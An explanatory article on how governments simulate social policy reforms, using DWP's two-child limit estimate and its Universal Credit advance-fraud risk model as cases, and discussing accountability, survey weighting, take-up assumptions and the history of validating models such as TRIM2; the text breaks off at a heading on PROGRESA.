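# Policy simulation in social policy: how governments test reforms on models, and who answers for the results

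## What governments simulate, and where responsibility can be lost

Policy simulation uses a model of a population to estimate a proposed policy's effects before a government adopts it. Finance and welfare ministries use it to cost tax changes, count who gains and who loses from a benefit reform, and project poverty rates. They also use models that give each person's case a risk score, a number that ranks it by the predicted chance of some outcome, such as an incorrect claim. Both kinds of model draw on records about people, and both influence what people receive. But a simulation estimates effects on a population without singling anyone out, whereas a risk score is about a particular claimant, whose payment may be delayed. This difference affects how people can test each kind of model and who can complain about it.

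### A benefit reform and a request for an advance

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. From April 2017 it generally paid the child amount only for a family's first two children, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would end this two-child limit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated the effect with its Policy Simulation Model, a microsimulation that applies benefit rules to survey records of individual households and adds up the results. DWP's *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025) estimates that ending the limit would leave 450,000 fewer children in relative low income, after housing costs, in 2029–30, a figure rounded to the nearest 50,000. The department warns that the model is static, meaning that it leaves out any change in how much people work or in how many eligible families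 claim.

In the same benefit, DWP uses a model to score individual requests for advance payments. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment; in 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a machine-learning classifier trained on the outcomes of past advances, which estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests, so the employee does not know whether the model picked a particular one.

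### From Orcutt's proposal to AI tools

The idea of simulating a society household by household dates from the 1950s. The American economist Guy Orcutt thought that the models of his day were poor at predicting the effects of alternative government actions, and that they produced only totals, not how outcomes were spread across people. Orcutt (1957), in *A new type of socio-economic system*, showed the problem with totals in a small example. In it, 100 people each have an input X and an output Y, where Y is 0 if X is 0, and 1 if X is 1 or 2. If everyone has an X of 1, the inputs and outputs both sum to 100. If 50 people have an X of 0 and 50 have an X of 2, the inputs still sum to 100 but the outputs sum to 50, so the total input is not enough to work out the total output. Many benefit rules work this way (thresholds, caps, limits on the number of children), so national income totals are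 a poor guide to how many families a rule will affect.

Orcutt proposed to model individual people, households and firms. Each would have a set of probabilities of doing various things in a given month, depending on characteristics such as age and marital status, and the computer would draw random numbers to determine what each one did. If an event had a probability of 0.139, it would happen when a number drawn from 1 to 1,000 was 139 or lower. The results would feed into the following month, and the analyst would count the simulated population much as a census counts a real one. His illustration contained only men, women and married couples, and it simulated marriages, divorces, births and deaths. He thought a large machine such as the IBM 704 could handle tens of thousands of units.

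Governments mostly adopted the simpler half of Orcutt's proposal. DWP's model starts from real households and adds them up, as he wanted, but its households do not react to anything. According to a US National Academies volume, microsimulation had largely not fulfilled the potential Orcutt foresaw, partly because the necessary knowledge was hard to obtain. Other researchers have tried to add reactions with agent-based models, in which simulated people follow rules and affect one another. More recent attempts use language-model simulation, in which a large language model is given a description of a person and produces the answers that person would supposedly give.

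Official interest in AI for policymaking has grown quickly since 2025, though much of it concerns simpler tasks than simulation. *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* (Padfield, 2025), written from i.AI, a UK government AI team, describes tools that would process consultation responses and detect delivery problems early. The innovation charity Nesta has piloted an evidence-search tool with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*). Singapore comes closer to simulation with AI personas on which officials test government messages before release, described in GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*. Argentina's digital twin of society, a model that government records are meant to keep up to date, is more ambitious still.

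In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, a former member of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, uses past failures to argue for new tools. One is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid private companies by results, although reoffending data take two years to arrive. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Because the ministry did have a forecast, the episode seems to support piloting at least as strongly as it supports better modelling.

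### Baseline, treatment effect, backtest and validation

DWP's figure of 450,000 children is the difference between two scenarios, which are runs of a policy simulation with stated rules, data and assumptions. DWP compared a scenario without the two-child limit with a baseline in which existing rules stay in force. A baseline can differ from the present day because the effects of existing rules can change over time. The two-child limit applied only to children born after it began, so it affected more families each year. DWP estimated that it accounted for 300,000 children in relative low income in 2025–26 and would have accounted for 450,000 by 2029–30.

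For the same reason, the 450,000 figure does not predict how far child poverty will fall. DWP's *Low income poverty projections for children, FYE 2025 to FYE 2030* (2025) projects that the number of children in relative low income will fall by 400,000 over those five years, to 4.3 million. That is the change from 2025 to 2030, whereas the 450,000 is the difference between 2030 with the reform and 2030 without it. A total can fall by less than a reform's effect if other factors push it up.

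The treatment effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly for a given family, because a family lives under one set of rules at a time. A trial estimates the effect by comparing groups of people, preferably assigned at random, while a simulation calculates both outcomes. Orcutt remarked in the 1980s that social scientists who build models had seldom run experiments, mainly, he supposed, because of the cost. Simulation is much cheaper, but if its assumptions about behaviour are wrong, the estimated effect will also be wrong, and the error won't be visible in the output.

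For a risk score, developers usually begin with a backtest, in which they run the model on past cases whose outcomes they already know and count how often it was right. Validation means checking a model's output against evidence that nobody used to build it, so a backtest counts as validation only if it uses records that the developers kept aside. Even then, it validates the model only for the period and the kind of case that those records cover.

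Official usage is a little different. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to quality in UK government analysis, distinguishes verification, checking that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, checking that it suits its intended purpose. A benefit model might apply every rule correctly and still be a poor guide to a reform that changes how many people claim. Validation in the stricter sense is difficult for population scenarios anyway, because the conditions they assume may never occur. Now that the two-child limit has gone, no one can check a projection of 2030 with the limit still in place against real data.

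### Six steps from records to payments

Six steps lead from a government's records to the payment a family gets. They are much the same for both kinds of model, though different people carry them out.

| Step | Changing a benefit | Scoring a claim | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Household survey, caseload forecasts | Past requests and their outcomes | Affected people supply the data; the department holds them |
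| Model | Benefit rules written as a program | Classifier that learns from past outcomes | Commissioner asks for it; developer builds it |
| Test | Checks on the program and against outside figures | Backtest, comparison between groups | Analyst, and an independent checker |
| Scenario | Reform compared with baseline | Estimate of how many cases a cut-off would send for review | Analyst runs it; commissioner accepts it |
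| Decision | Bill or regulations | Approval for use | Minister and legislator for a law; usually officials for a tool |
| Delivery | Payments under the new rules | Review of the flagged claim | Caseworker and affected person |

The Government Analysis Function divides the early steps among four roles. The commissioner requests the work and accepts it as fit for purpose, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it, and the approver scrutinises what the analyst and assurer have done. One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and assurer must always be different people. Each role must have one person with overall accountability, even where a committee does the work.

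The person affected by a reform is a source of data at the start of the process and gets a payment or a refusal at the end. Other people make all the choices in between.

### What it takes to be accountable

Under the definition most useful here, from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement, and see to it that consequences follow. Putting a person's name on a form is not enough to meet this definition. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman or a professional body. Consequences need not be punishments. A forum may be able to block or amend a decision, and many ombudsmen cannot impose sanctions but are good at getting redress for the people who complain to them. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because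 otherwise the actor is only providing information.

On this view, accountability requires openness, but openness alone is not enough. DWP's public record of its advances model lists the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the responsible owner, which helps anyone who wants to ask questions. But DWP withholds the model's architecture, training data and scale of use from the record, under an exemption in freedom of information law. Whether the owner is accountable in Bovens's sense depends on who can demand those details and act on the answers.

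van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, a United Nations University article from August 2026, recommends AI simulation for choosing between policy options and adds that AI cannot be held accountable, while human policymakers can. That is right as far as it goes, but it does not settle which human. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to a policy, and so many of them move on before it takes effect, that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. A model adds more hands. UK rules make a department's accounting officer, its most senior official for spending, answerable for having proper checks on models in place, which is a narrower duty than answering for any one estimate. An accountability gap is a stage at which a model shapes a decision but no identified person or body must justify it or put it right. The chain is especially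 liable to such gaps at two places.

### When an estimate becomes a law

The Act removing the two-child limit received Royal Assent on 18 March 2026. The UK government's press release, *Two-child limit scrapped* (2026), put the simulated figure in its headline, which refers to a "Bill to lift 450,000 children out of poverty". The notes at the foot call the number an estimate, but the headline and the minister's quotation do not.

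Other figures for the same reform were available. An answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gives DWP's earlier estimate for 2029–30 as 350,000, based on an older version of the model and older economic assumptions. Full Fact's *Child poverty and the two-child benefit limit* lists 480,000 from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, and 630,000 "in the long run" from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which used a different measure of poverty. None of these is necessarily a mistake. But DWP's estimate rose from 350,000 to 450,000 without any change in the proposed reform, and a legislator who wanted to know why would have had to ask about the model.

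Legislators can question ministers, who have to answer, so there is a forum of a kind. Courts are in a weaker position. In *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a human rights challenge to the two-child limit, finding that it had an objective and reasonable justification. According to UKSC Blog's (2021) summary of the ruling, courts may use material before Parliament as background on a law's aims and likely impact, but a statute's proportionality does not depend on the quality of the reasons its supporters gave in debate. A bad estimate, even one that swayed many votes, would therefore apparently not by itself make the resulting statute disproportionate. A family can appeal against a wrong benefit payment but has no comparable way to appeal against the scenario that helped to bring about the rule.

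### When a test on old records stands in for live use

People can challenge the individual decisions that risk scores lead to, but responsibility can be lost earlier, between testing a model and putting it into use. If a model does well when tested on past cases (a backtest), officials may treat it as proven, even though fraudsters change their methods, the mix of claimants shifts, and past records contain only what earlier caseworkers looked for and found.

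DWP kept checking the model after deployment by sending caseworkers a random sample of advance requests alongside those the model had flagged. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that in 2024–25 the model was around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, younger claimants were more likely to be flagged and their flags were more often correct, while older claimants were also more likely to be flagged but their flags were less often correct. Non-UK nationals were flagged more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers turned down flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and decided to retrain it while keeping it in use.

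Even this evidence has limits. A flag counts as correct when a caseworker refuses the advance, so accuracy is measured against an official's judgement. Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which DWP had enough data. DWP also carried out the assessment itself, although the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, has considered it together with reports from the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner's Office.

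Claimants can appeal against a refused advance in the ordinary way, but there is no separate procedure for challenging the model. Caseworkers cannot tell claimants that the model selected them, because the department withholds that fact from caseworkers to guard against bias. If the caseworker clears the request, the claimant typically waits one extra day and has no refusal to appeal against.

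## How a tax and benefit model turns a reform into numbers

A static microsimulation calculates each household's taxes and benefits under the baseline rules and again under the reform, then adds up the differences. DWP's Policy Simulation Model, the source of the two-child limit estimate, is one example. In slides for a meeting of model users, DWP (2023) describes four steps: preparing the survey data, projecting them to future years, applying the tax and benefit rules, and comparing the two sets of results.

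### Households and weights

Most UK models start from the Family Resources Survey, in which interviewers ask private households about their earnings, benefits and housing costs. Each record has a weight, which is the number of people or households it represents in the country. The 2023–24 survey reached 16,754 households containing 36,248 people. *UKMOD Country Report 2023-2030* (van de Ven and Popova, 2026), which documents a University of Essex model, reports that the weights scale these up to 67.5 million people in 28.8 million households. The average person in the sample represents about 1,860 people, but individual weights range from 287 to 25,326. The survey leaves out homeless people and anyone living in a care home, prison or student hall, so a model that uses it cannot show how a reform affects them.

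If a rule applies to few families, the estimate depends on few survey records. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, draws on DWP's model for its own forecasts. OBR (2018) described one group of single tax credit claimants that was expected to account for just over 170,000 Universal Credit cases. The survey had around 25 records for this group, so each record stood for nearly 7,000 cases. Analysts can enlarge the sample by pooling several survey years, as the Scottish Government did when it combined three years and divided the weights by three, but the pooled data are older.

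The survey also undercounts benefits. In 2023–24 it implied that 3.3 million households were receiving Universal Credit, when DWP's own records showed 5.4 million. According to DWP's *Family Resources Survey Transformation* (2026), the survey published from March 2026 uses administrative records in place of people's answers for the roughly 95 per cent of adults whom DWP can match to a National Insurance number. On 2023–24 data, this raises the Universal Credit figure to 4.3 million. Across the main benefits, it halves the average undercount over three years, from 18 to 9 per cent. The rest of the undercount remains because the sample contains too few benefit recipients, as DWP concluded in *Family Resources Survey Transformation* (2024), and better records about the people in the sample cannot fix that. DWP published its estimate for the two-child limit before the March 2026 change.

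### Projecting the sample to a future year

To estimate poverty in 2029–30, analysts use households interviewed several years earlier to represent future households. Uprating increases each amount of money in a record by its forecast growth, so a wage of £500 a week becomes £550 if forecasters expect wages to rise by 10 per cent. UKMOD, the Essex model, uprates incomes but changes nothing else about the households. The baseline can still change a good deal. For example, UKMOD's rules keep the income tax personal allowance at £12,570 every year to 2030 while earnings grow, so simulated tax bills rise without any reform.

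DWP also recalculates the weights for each future year, so that the sample agrees with official projections of population, employment and benefit caseloads. The new weights must satisfy

Σⱼ xᵢⱼωⱼ = Xᵢ for every target i

where ωⱼ is the new weight of record j, Xᵢ is a target such as the number of Universal Credit claimants, and xᵢⱼ is what the record contributes to that target (1 for a claimant, 0 for anyone else). Many sets of weights would do, and DWP's software picks the set closest to the original survey weights. If the claimants in the sample represent 4 million people and the forecast is 5 million, their weights have to rise by a quarter on average, while other weights adjust to keep the totals for age, region and housing tenure right. DWP has hundreds of these targets, and well over 1,000 when it includes regional ones.

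This makes the model match official forecasts, as its users in government have asked, but also makes it harder to check. A match with a target is no evidence of accuracy, because the weights guarantee it. DWP acknowledges that this makes validation "tricky", so it compares the model with figures it did not use as targets, such as those for spending and small subgroups. Spending is a useful check because the benefit targets are numbers of claimants, not amounts of money. In 2023–24 the average award among people who reported Universal Credit in the survey was £930 a month, against £802 in DWP's records, so weights that produce the right number of claimants can still produce the wrong total for spending.

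### Coding the rules and comparing two runs

The analysts then write the tax and benefit rules as a program and run it on every record. A means-tested award depends on income after tax, so the program has to calculate tax first. It cannot calculate some benefits because the survey lacks the information that decides who qualifies, such as a medical assessment. *Policy Simulation Model*, an older DWP presentation by McDonagh and Chomik using 2008–09 data, lists Attendance Allowance, a disability benefit for older people, among those that the model copied from people's survey answers. EUROMOD, the equivalent model for the European Union, usually copies pensions in the same way because its data lack people's contribution histories. To simulate a reform that changes who qualifies for such a benefit, analysts need an extra assumption about which recipients would lose it.

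Two formulas turn the household results into national ones. The change in annual cost is the weighted sum of new entitlement minus old:

Change in cost = 52 × Σₕ wₕ(bₕ,new − bₕ,old)

Here wₕ is the weight of household h and bₕ is its weekly benefit. A negative result is a saving. The poverty count is the weighted number of households below the poverty line:

Households in poverty = Σₕ wₕpₕ

where pₕ is 1 if the household's income is below the line and 0 if it is not. Analysts calculate this count for each run and subtract. To count people instead, as official UK statistics do, they multiply each weight by the number of people in the household.

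The UK's relative poverty line is 60 per cent of median income, with incomes adjusted for household size. DWP's *How low income is measured in households below average income* gives the example of an income of £300 a week, which counts as £300 for a couple, £214 for a couple with two young children and £448 for a single person. A reform that raises the median also raises the poverty line. The government's other main measure, absolute low income, avoids this by fixing the line in one year and adjusting it only for inflation.

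The estimated fall in child poverty depends heavily on the measure used. DWP's headline figure of 450,000 children uses relative income after housing costs. From the same comparison of scenarios, DWP also estimated a fall of 300,000 on relative income before housing costs, and of 250,000 on absolute income after housing costs. It estimated that 2 million children would live in households that gain money, over four times as many as would move out of poverty on the headline measure.

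### A £20 cut for five households

Suppose a government cuts a weekly benefit by £20, or to zero for anyone who gets less than that. Five invented records represent 10,000 households. All are couples without children, so their incomes need no adjustment for household size. The poverty line is £360 a week, and the cut does not change it.

| Household | Weight | Benefit before | Benefit after | Income before | Income after |
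|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,000 | £120 | £100 | £300 | £280 |
| B | 2,000 | £80 | £60 | £370 | £350 |
| C | 1,500 | £60 | £40 | £385 | £365 |
| D | 2,500 | £15 | £0 | £450 | £435 |
| E | 3,000 | £0 | £0 | £700 | £700 |

The weekly saving is 1,000 × £20 + 2,000 × £20 + 1,500 × £20 + 2,500 × £15, which is £127,500, or £6.63 million a year. Households A to D all lose, and together they represent 7,000 households. Before the cut, only A is below the poverty line, so 1,000 households are in poverty. Afterwards B is below it too, which adds 2,000 households and brings the count to 3,000. A also becomes poorer, but this doesn't change the count because A was already below the line.

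This assumes that everyone entitled to the benefit claims it. If only 80 per cent of each group does, the saving falls by a fifth, to £102,000 a week, and the number of losers falls to 5,600. People who do not claim are poorer in both runs. Without the benefit, B's income would be £290 and C's £325, both below the line, so poverty in the baseline is 1,000 + 400 + 300 = 1,700 households. After the cut it is 3,300. Lower take-up raises poverty in both runs but makes the cut look less harmful, because the cut does not affect people who were not claiming.

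If take-up is full again but C has an income of £379 instead of £385, with the same benefit, the cut takes C to £359, which is below the poverty line. Poverty then rises by 3,500 households instead of 2,000.

| Result | Full take-up | 80% take-up | Full take-up, C at £379 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly saving | £127,500 | £102,000 | £127,500 |
| Households losing | 7,000 | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| In poverty, baseline | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
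| In poverty, reform | 3,000 | 3,300 | 4,500 |
| Rise in poverty | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,500 |

A £6 difference in one record, well within the error people make when recalling their usual pay, changes the poverty result by three-quarters but doesn't change the saving. These jumps partly cancel out across thousands of records, but a poverty estimate is still generally more sensitive to small errors than a cost estimate from the same run, especially where many households have incomes close to the poverty line.

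### Where take-up assumptions come from

Models usually assign take-up one household at a time. UKMOD starts with the entitled households that reported receiving the benefit. If they make up a share R of all entitled households and the target take-up rate is T, the program gives the benefit to a random share (T − R)/(1 − R) of the rest. With R at 60 per cent and T at 80 per cent, half of the entitled households that did not report the benefit receive it in the simulation. If R is above T, the program removes the benefit from some of the households that reported it.

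In the example, if a random draw made B a non-claimant, the weekly saving would fall to £87,500 and poverty would not rise, because B would be below the line in both runs. One draw matters much less in a national sample, though it could still matter for a group with 25 records.

The targets are old and uneven. Van de Ven and Popova assume that 69 per cent of those entitled to the main part of Pension Credit claim it, and 37 per cent of those entitled only to the smaller savings part. For Working Tax Credit without children, the figure was 32 per cent. As far as they know, the government has not updated its take-up statistics for people under pension age since 2021. DWP states in *Income-related benefits* that it cannot at present estimate take-up of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

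Popova, Vella and colleagues (2026), in *Unclaimed support*, used UKMOD to work out who was entitled to benefits between 2008 and 2023 and compared this with who reported receiving them. They found substantial and persistent non-take-up, and take-up of working-age means-tested support fell gradually as Universal Credit replaced older benefits. This approach depends on people reporting their benefits correctly, because a claimant who doesn't mention Universal Credit to an interviewer cannot be distinguished from someone who never claimed it.

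### What static models leave out

UKMOD generally assumes that changing the size of a benefit does not change the share of people who claim it. This is doubtful for large changes, since a bigger award gives people more reason to apply. The simulation also leaves out changes in work, such as a parent taking a job after losing a benefit or cutting their hours after gaining one.

Effects on health and most of the work of running a benefit are also missing. DWP's model estimates the money paid to claimants but not the cost of assessing and paying them, and it calculates entitlement without accounting for backlogs or appeals. Sometimes the government is counting on the omitted effects. DWP's *Child Poverty Strategy* (2025) says the department could not include measures such as spending on housing, childcare and parental employment where these do not directly affect incomes in the short term. DWP's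 *Spring statement social security changes* (2025) also left extra employment support out of its estimate for that year's welfare bill.

A behavioural model adds people's reactions to a reform, most often changes in work. The analyst uses the tax and benefit program to calculate what each person would take home with no job, a part-time job or a full-time one. A statistical model fitted to people's past choices then gives the probability of each option. When a reform changes the take-home amounts, the probabilities change, and the analyst recalculates costs and poverty with the new pattern of work. Some static models can supply the take-home amounts. According to the University of Antwerp's *EUROMOD*, expert users can link the EUROMOD model to labour supply or macroeconomic models.

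In the five-household example, suppose that 200 of the 2,000 households that B represents respond to the cut by earning £40 more a week, and that the benefit falls by 55p for each extra pound earned. Ignoring tax, each loses another £22 of benefit and ends up with £368, above the poverty line. The government's weekly saving grows by £4,400, and the rise in poverty shrinks from 2,000 households to 1,800. The result now depends on the figure of 200, which comes from past behaviour under different rules. A static model assumes that no household responds, which is probably wrong for many reforms but is an easy assumption to see.

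Dynamic models simulate how people's lives change over time. A 40-year-old in the survey is still 40 in DWP's static run for 2029–30, although the new weights may make that record represent more or fewer people. In a dynamic model, the same person ages year by year and may marry, have children, lose a job or fall ill. Random draws of the kind Orcutt proposed usually determine these events. This approach suits pensions, which depend on decades of earnings and contributions. DWP's dynamic pension model, Pensim2, has a horizon of 100 years and covers earnings, housing and savings. Errors can accumulate over such a period, and Pensim2 relies heavily on outside projections to constrain its totals. A model can also be both dynamic and behavioural, but it then has many more assumptions to check.

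### Who owns the models, and who can inspect them

DWP owns the Policy Simulation Model and has a dedicated team to maintain it. Analysts across the department run reforms on it through an interface. DWP says that "only limited information is available on it outside of government" because the department owns the model. Outsiders can read DWP's published estimates and summaries of the method, but they cannot rerun an official scenario on the model itself.

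EUROMOD is much more open. The European Commission's *EUROMOD Microsimulation* states that the EU and the University of Essex jointly own the rights to the model, and that the Commission's Joint Research Centre has had sole responsibility for running it since January 2021. The model covers all 27 member states. It usually assumes that people claim every benefit they are entitled to and pay all the tax they owe, though users can switch on corrections for some countries. According to the Commission's *Access step-by-step*, anyone can download the software's source code and the coded policy rules, but access to the household data is restricted. A researcher's institution needs recognition from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which may take about four weeks, and approval of the research proposal may take another eight.

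UKMOD, run by the Centre for Microsimulation and Policy Analysis (CeMPA) at Essex, began as the British part of EUROMOD and still uses its software. CeMPA's *Accessing UKMOD* offers the rules and demonstration data free, along with a web version that lets anyone try a reform without permission to see the survey data. CeMPA describes the model as open-source, but the licence prohibits commercial use and the distribution of modified versions, both of which open-source licences normally allow. An outsider who finds a mistake can therefore report it but cannot publish a corrected copy.

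SOUTHMOD extends the approach to 13 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, including Ghana, Ecuador and Vietnam. The United Nations University's development economics institute, UNU-WIDER, manages these models with national partners. They also run on the EUROMOD software, and researchers can use them free for non-commercial work.

PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes the code of its UK and US models and runs a website where people can design reforms. Its main technical difference is how it corrects the survey data. PolicyEngine's *Methodology* explains that reweighting alone cannot correct for missing high incomes, because the survey has too few rich people to give more weight to. PolicyEngine therefore copies each person's record and gives the copy an income predicted from tax data. The copies start with a weight of zero, and the reweighting program then sets their final weights.

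The UK Treasury has tested PolicyEngine against its own model. *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024) reports that almost 60 per cent of National Insurance calculations from the two models were within 0.5 per cent of each other, which the Treasury considered very accurate. Income tax matched less well, which the Treasury thought was probably because comparable variables were hard to find. The Treasury was not using PolicyEngine at that point, but *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation*, from the Nuffield Foundation, one of PolicyEngine's funders, describes the tools as in use within government and by think tanks.

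Open models let outsiders challenge an official estimate, since anyone with access to the survey can run the same reform on UKMOD or PolicyEngine. But if their result differs from DWP's, they cannot easily tell why. The difference could come from the coded rules, the weights, the caseload forecasts or the take-up assumptions, and only DWP can examine all of these in its own model.

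## How well such forecasts have matched what happened

People who cannot inspect a model can still compare its forecasts with what later happened. This is difficult because most of the reforms that analysts simulate never take place. Citro and Hanushek, in *Microsimulation models for social welfare programs*, mention that officials used a single model to cost at least 200 variations of the 1977 US food stamp reform. Only one change of rules can take effect in a given year, as the National Academies point out, so researchers can rarely check a projected change directly. Even when a government adopts exactly the reform its analysts simulated, jobs, wages and prices change at the same time, which complicates the comparison.

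Researchers have four main ways around this. From weakest to strongest, they can compare the model's totals with official ones, rerun the model on a past year, vary its assumptions, or predict the result of a reform or experiment before seeing it.

### Four tests of a policy model

The easiest test is to run the model on current rules and compare the results with official figures. According to CeMPA's *UKMOD Country Report 2020-2026 published*, the model's annual report includes validation against external statistics. A large mismatch suggests a problem in the data or the coded rules. But a match is weak evidence that the model will predict a reform's effect correctly, because very different models can produce the same total. Suppose official figures show 1 million people claiming a benefit. One model contains 1 million entitled people, all of whom claim, and another contains 1.25 million,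 of whom 80 per cent claim. Both match the official total. If the government automatically paid everyone who is entitled, the first model would predict no new recipients and the second would predict 250,000.

Adjusting a model's data to match known totals does not necessarily make the data more accurate in other respects. The National Academies' 1991 chapter *Validation* describes Doyle and Trippe's test of MATH, a US food stamp model. They reweighted survey records for 1980 to represent 1984, using the true 1984 totals as targets. The reweighted sample was closer to the real population on the targeted characteristics. On others, such as household income relative to the poverty line, reweighting either did not improve the match or made it somewhat worse.

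A model can also get a total wrong and still be useful. If it has 5 per cent too many claimants in both the baseline and the reform, its estimate of the difference is only 5 per cent too high. The National Academies therefore advise treating estimated differences as generally more certain than levels. Entirely new benefits are harder to forecast because there is no existing caseload to subtract.

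Rerunning the model on a past year is a stronger test. Analysts apply a later year's rules to old survey data and compare the results with administrative records from that later year. They can also apply old rules to current data. Both methods show whether the model can reproduce a real change over time. They measure the total error but usually don't identify its cause. The year may also have been unusually easy or hard to predict, and if the rules barely changed, analysts learn little about how well the model would predict the effects of a major reform.

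Analysts vary the assumptions by replacing part of the model with a reasonable alternative and running it again. If the result hardly changes, that part probably doesn't matter much for the question, but a large change is a reason to have less confidence in the original estimate. This method cannot show which version is right, because it doesn't compare the results with what happened, and it misses any error that all the versions share. It is stronger than simply rerunning the model on a past year only when analysts combine the two, running every version on that year to see how far the versions disagree and which came closest.

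In the strongest test, researchers predict the result of a reform or experiment without using that result to build the model. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace this approach to the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden and colleagues forecast demand for San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened, then checked the forecast against actual use. In 1985 David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a randomised trial of a rent subsidy. He fitted the model to the families who had not been offered the subsidy, then used it to forecast the effect on those who had. Randomisation makes the two groups alike apart from the subsidy, so a bad forecast is the fault of the model. The same approach suits language-model simulations, provided the trial's results were not in the training data. A good prediction supports the model only for the population and the kind of policy in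 the trial.

### Sampling, input and behavioural error

Sampling error arises because the survey happened to reach some households and not others. Analysts can estimate it with the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw random samples from the survey records, allowing the same record to appear more than once, and run the model on each sample. The spread of the results shows roughly how much the estimate depends on who was in the survey. The National Academies thought sampling might well be the least important source of error, although nobody had measured the relative sizes. A narrow margin of error that covers only sampling can therefore make an estimate look more reliable than it is.

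Input error comes from wrong or missing data, such as the undercount of Universal Credit in the UK's household survey. In the United States, one such error lasted for years in simulations of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families with children. The major models regularly showed more than 90 per cent of eligible families claiming it, and analysts came to regard this as normal. In 1981 the Census Bureau made a seemingly minor change in how it coded family relationships. This added about 1 million eligible families who were less likely than average to claim, and the simulated rate fell to about 80 per cent. Agencies' routine comparisons of their models could not have exposed the mistake, because the models all gave similar results.

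Behavioural error comes from wrong assumptions about how people will respond to a reform, for example by claiming a benefit or working fewer hours. Static models leave these responses out, but models that include them can be wrong too. In the 1970s the US government ran trials of a negative income tax, which guaranteed families a minimum income and withdrew it gradually as they earned more. According to a summary by Burtless that Todd and Wolpin cite, statistical models had generally implied a somewhat stronger effect of tax rates on working hours than the trials found. The trials also had design problems, so researchers did not assume that the models were at fault.

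Comparing a model with current totals can expose input error, but it cannot measure behavioural error, since nobody has yet reacted to the reform.

### The 1991 review and its test of TRIM2

The US National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) was the first major evaluation of these models since 1977. The panel found only 13 validation studies from more than 20 years of use, though developers had built at least six major models and 10 to 20 minor ones in that time. Nine of the studies compared a model with real outcomes, and only one of those nine clearly did so more than once.

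In their summary, Citro and Hanushek call this a "woeful lack of validation activities" and conclude that the overall uncertainty of the estimates was virtually unknown. They were more confident about the computer code, which modellers had long been checking, so the models probably applied the rules as specified.

The panel partly blamed the way policy is made. Analysts had to produce many estimates quickly, and decision makers wanted precise numbers that added up. Legislators rarely asked how reliable an estimate was. The National Research Council gives the example of a reform with an estimated cost of $25 billion, for which the likely range might be $22 billion to $28 billion or $1 billion to $49 billion.

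The panel then ran a test itself, which Cohen, Billard and colleagues (1991), in *A Validation Experiment with TRIM2*, describe. TRIM2 was a model that the Department of Health and Human Services used to cost changes to welfare programmes. The researchers gave it data for 1983, applied the AFDC rules of 1987, and compared the results with official records of the 1987 caseload. They also varied three parts of the model:

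- whether to correct for people the survey had missed (two options)
- how to spread a year's earnings over the months (two options)
- how to project the 1983 sample to 1987 (four options, including leaving it alone)

This made 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions, all of which had seemed reasonable in advance.

The number of people in AFDC actually rose by 98,000 over the four years, or 2.7 per cent. Forecasts from the 16 versions ranged from a fall of 213,000 to a rise of 293,000. Total benefits rose by $2.5 billion, while the forecast increases ranged from $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion. No version was best overall. The correction for missed people and the projection method substantially changed most results, while the treatment of monthly earnings mattered much less.

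The researchers projected the sample using actual population and economic figures for 1987, which made the test easier than a real forecast, since an analyst working in 1983 would have had only predictions of those figures. But unemployment fell from 8 to 5 per cent over the period, which made the caseload harder to predict. AFDC's rules hardly changed, so the test shows little about how well TRIM2 would have predicted the effects of a major reform.

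The test also revealed an unexpected error in the input data. Some runs on the 1983 data came closer to the actual 1987 figures than runs on the 1987 data did. The researchers found that the later survey contained too few eligible families in eight states. In Connecticut the simulated number of eligible families had dropped by 29 per cent in a year. The exercise took about 1,400 hours of staff time and cost about $60,000, though the National Academies thought these figures were probably too low.

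Another of the 13 studies, by Kormendi and Meguire, tested TRIM2 on the changes between 1979 and 1985. The model's errors were generally 5 to 30 per cent for the number of families on benefits but only 1 to 6 per cent for the amount paid. The smaller errors for payments are surprising, because TRIM2's operators routinely adjusted the model to match the number of AFDC recipients but not the amount spent.

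Long-range models had even less evidence behind them. DYNASIM and PRISM both simulated people's working lives to project their pensions. For men aged 65 in the year 2000, DYNASIM projected an average private pension of $3,509 and PRISM projected $6,160. Haveman and Lacker compared the two models in 1984 and identified likely reasons for the gap, but could not say which projection was more reliable.

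### Predicting the effect of PROGRESA

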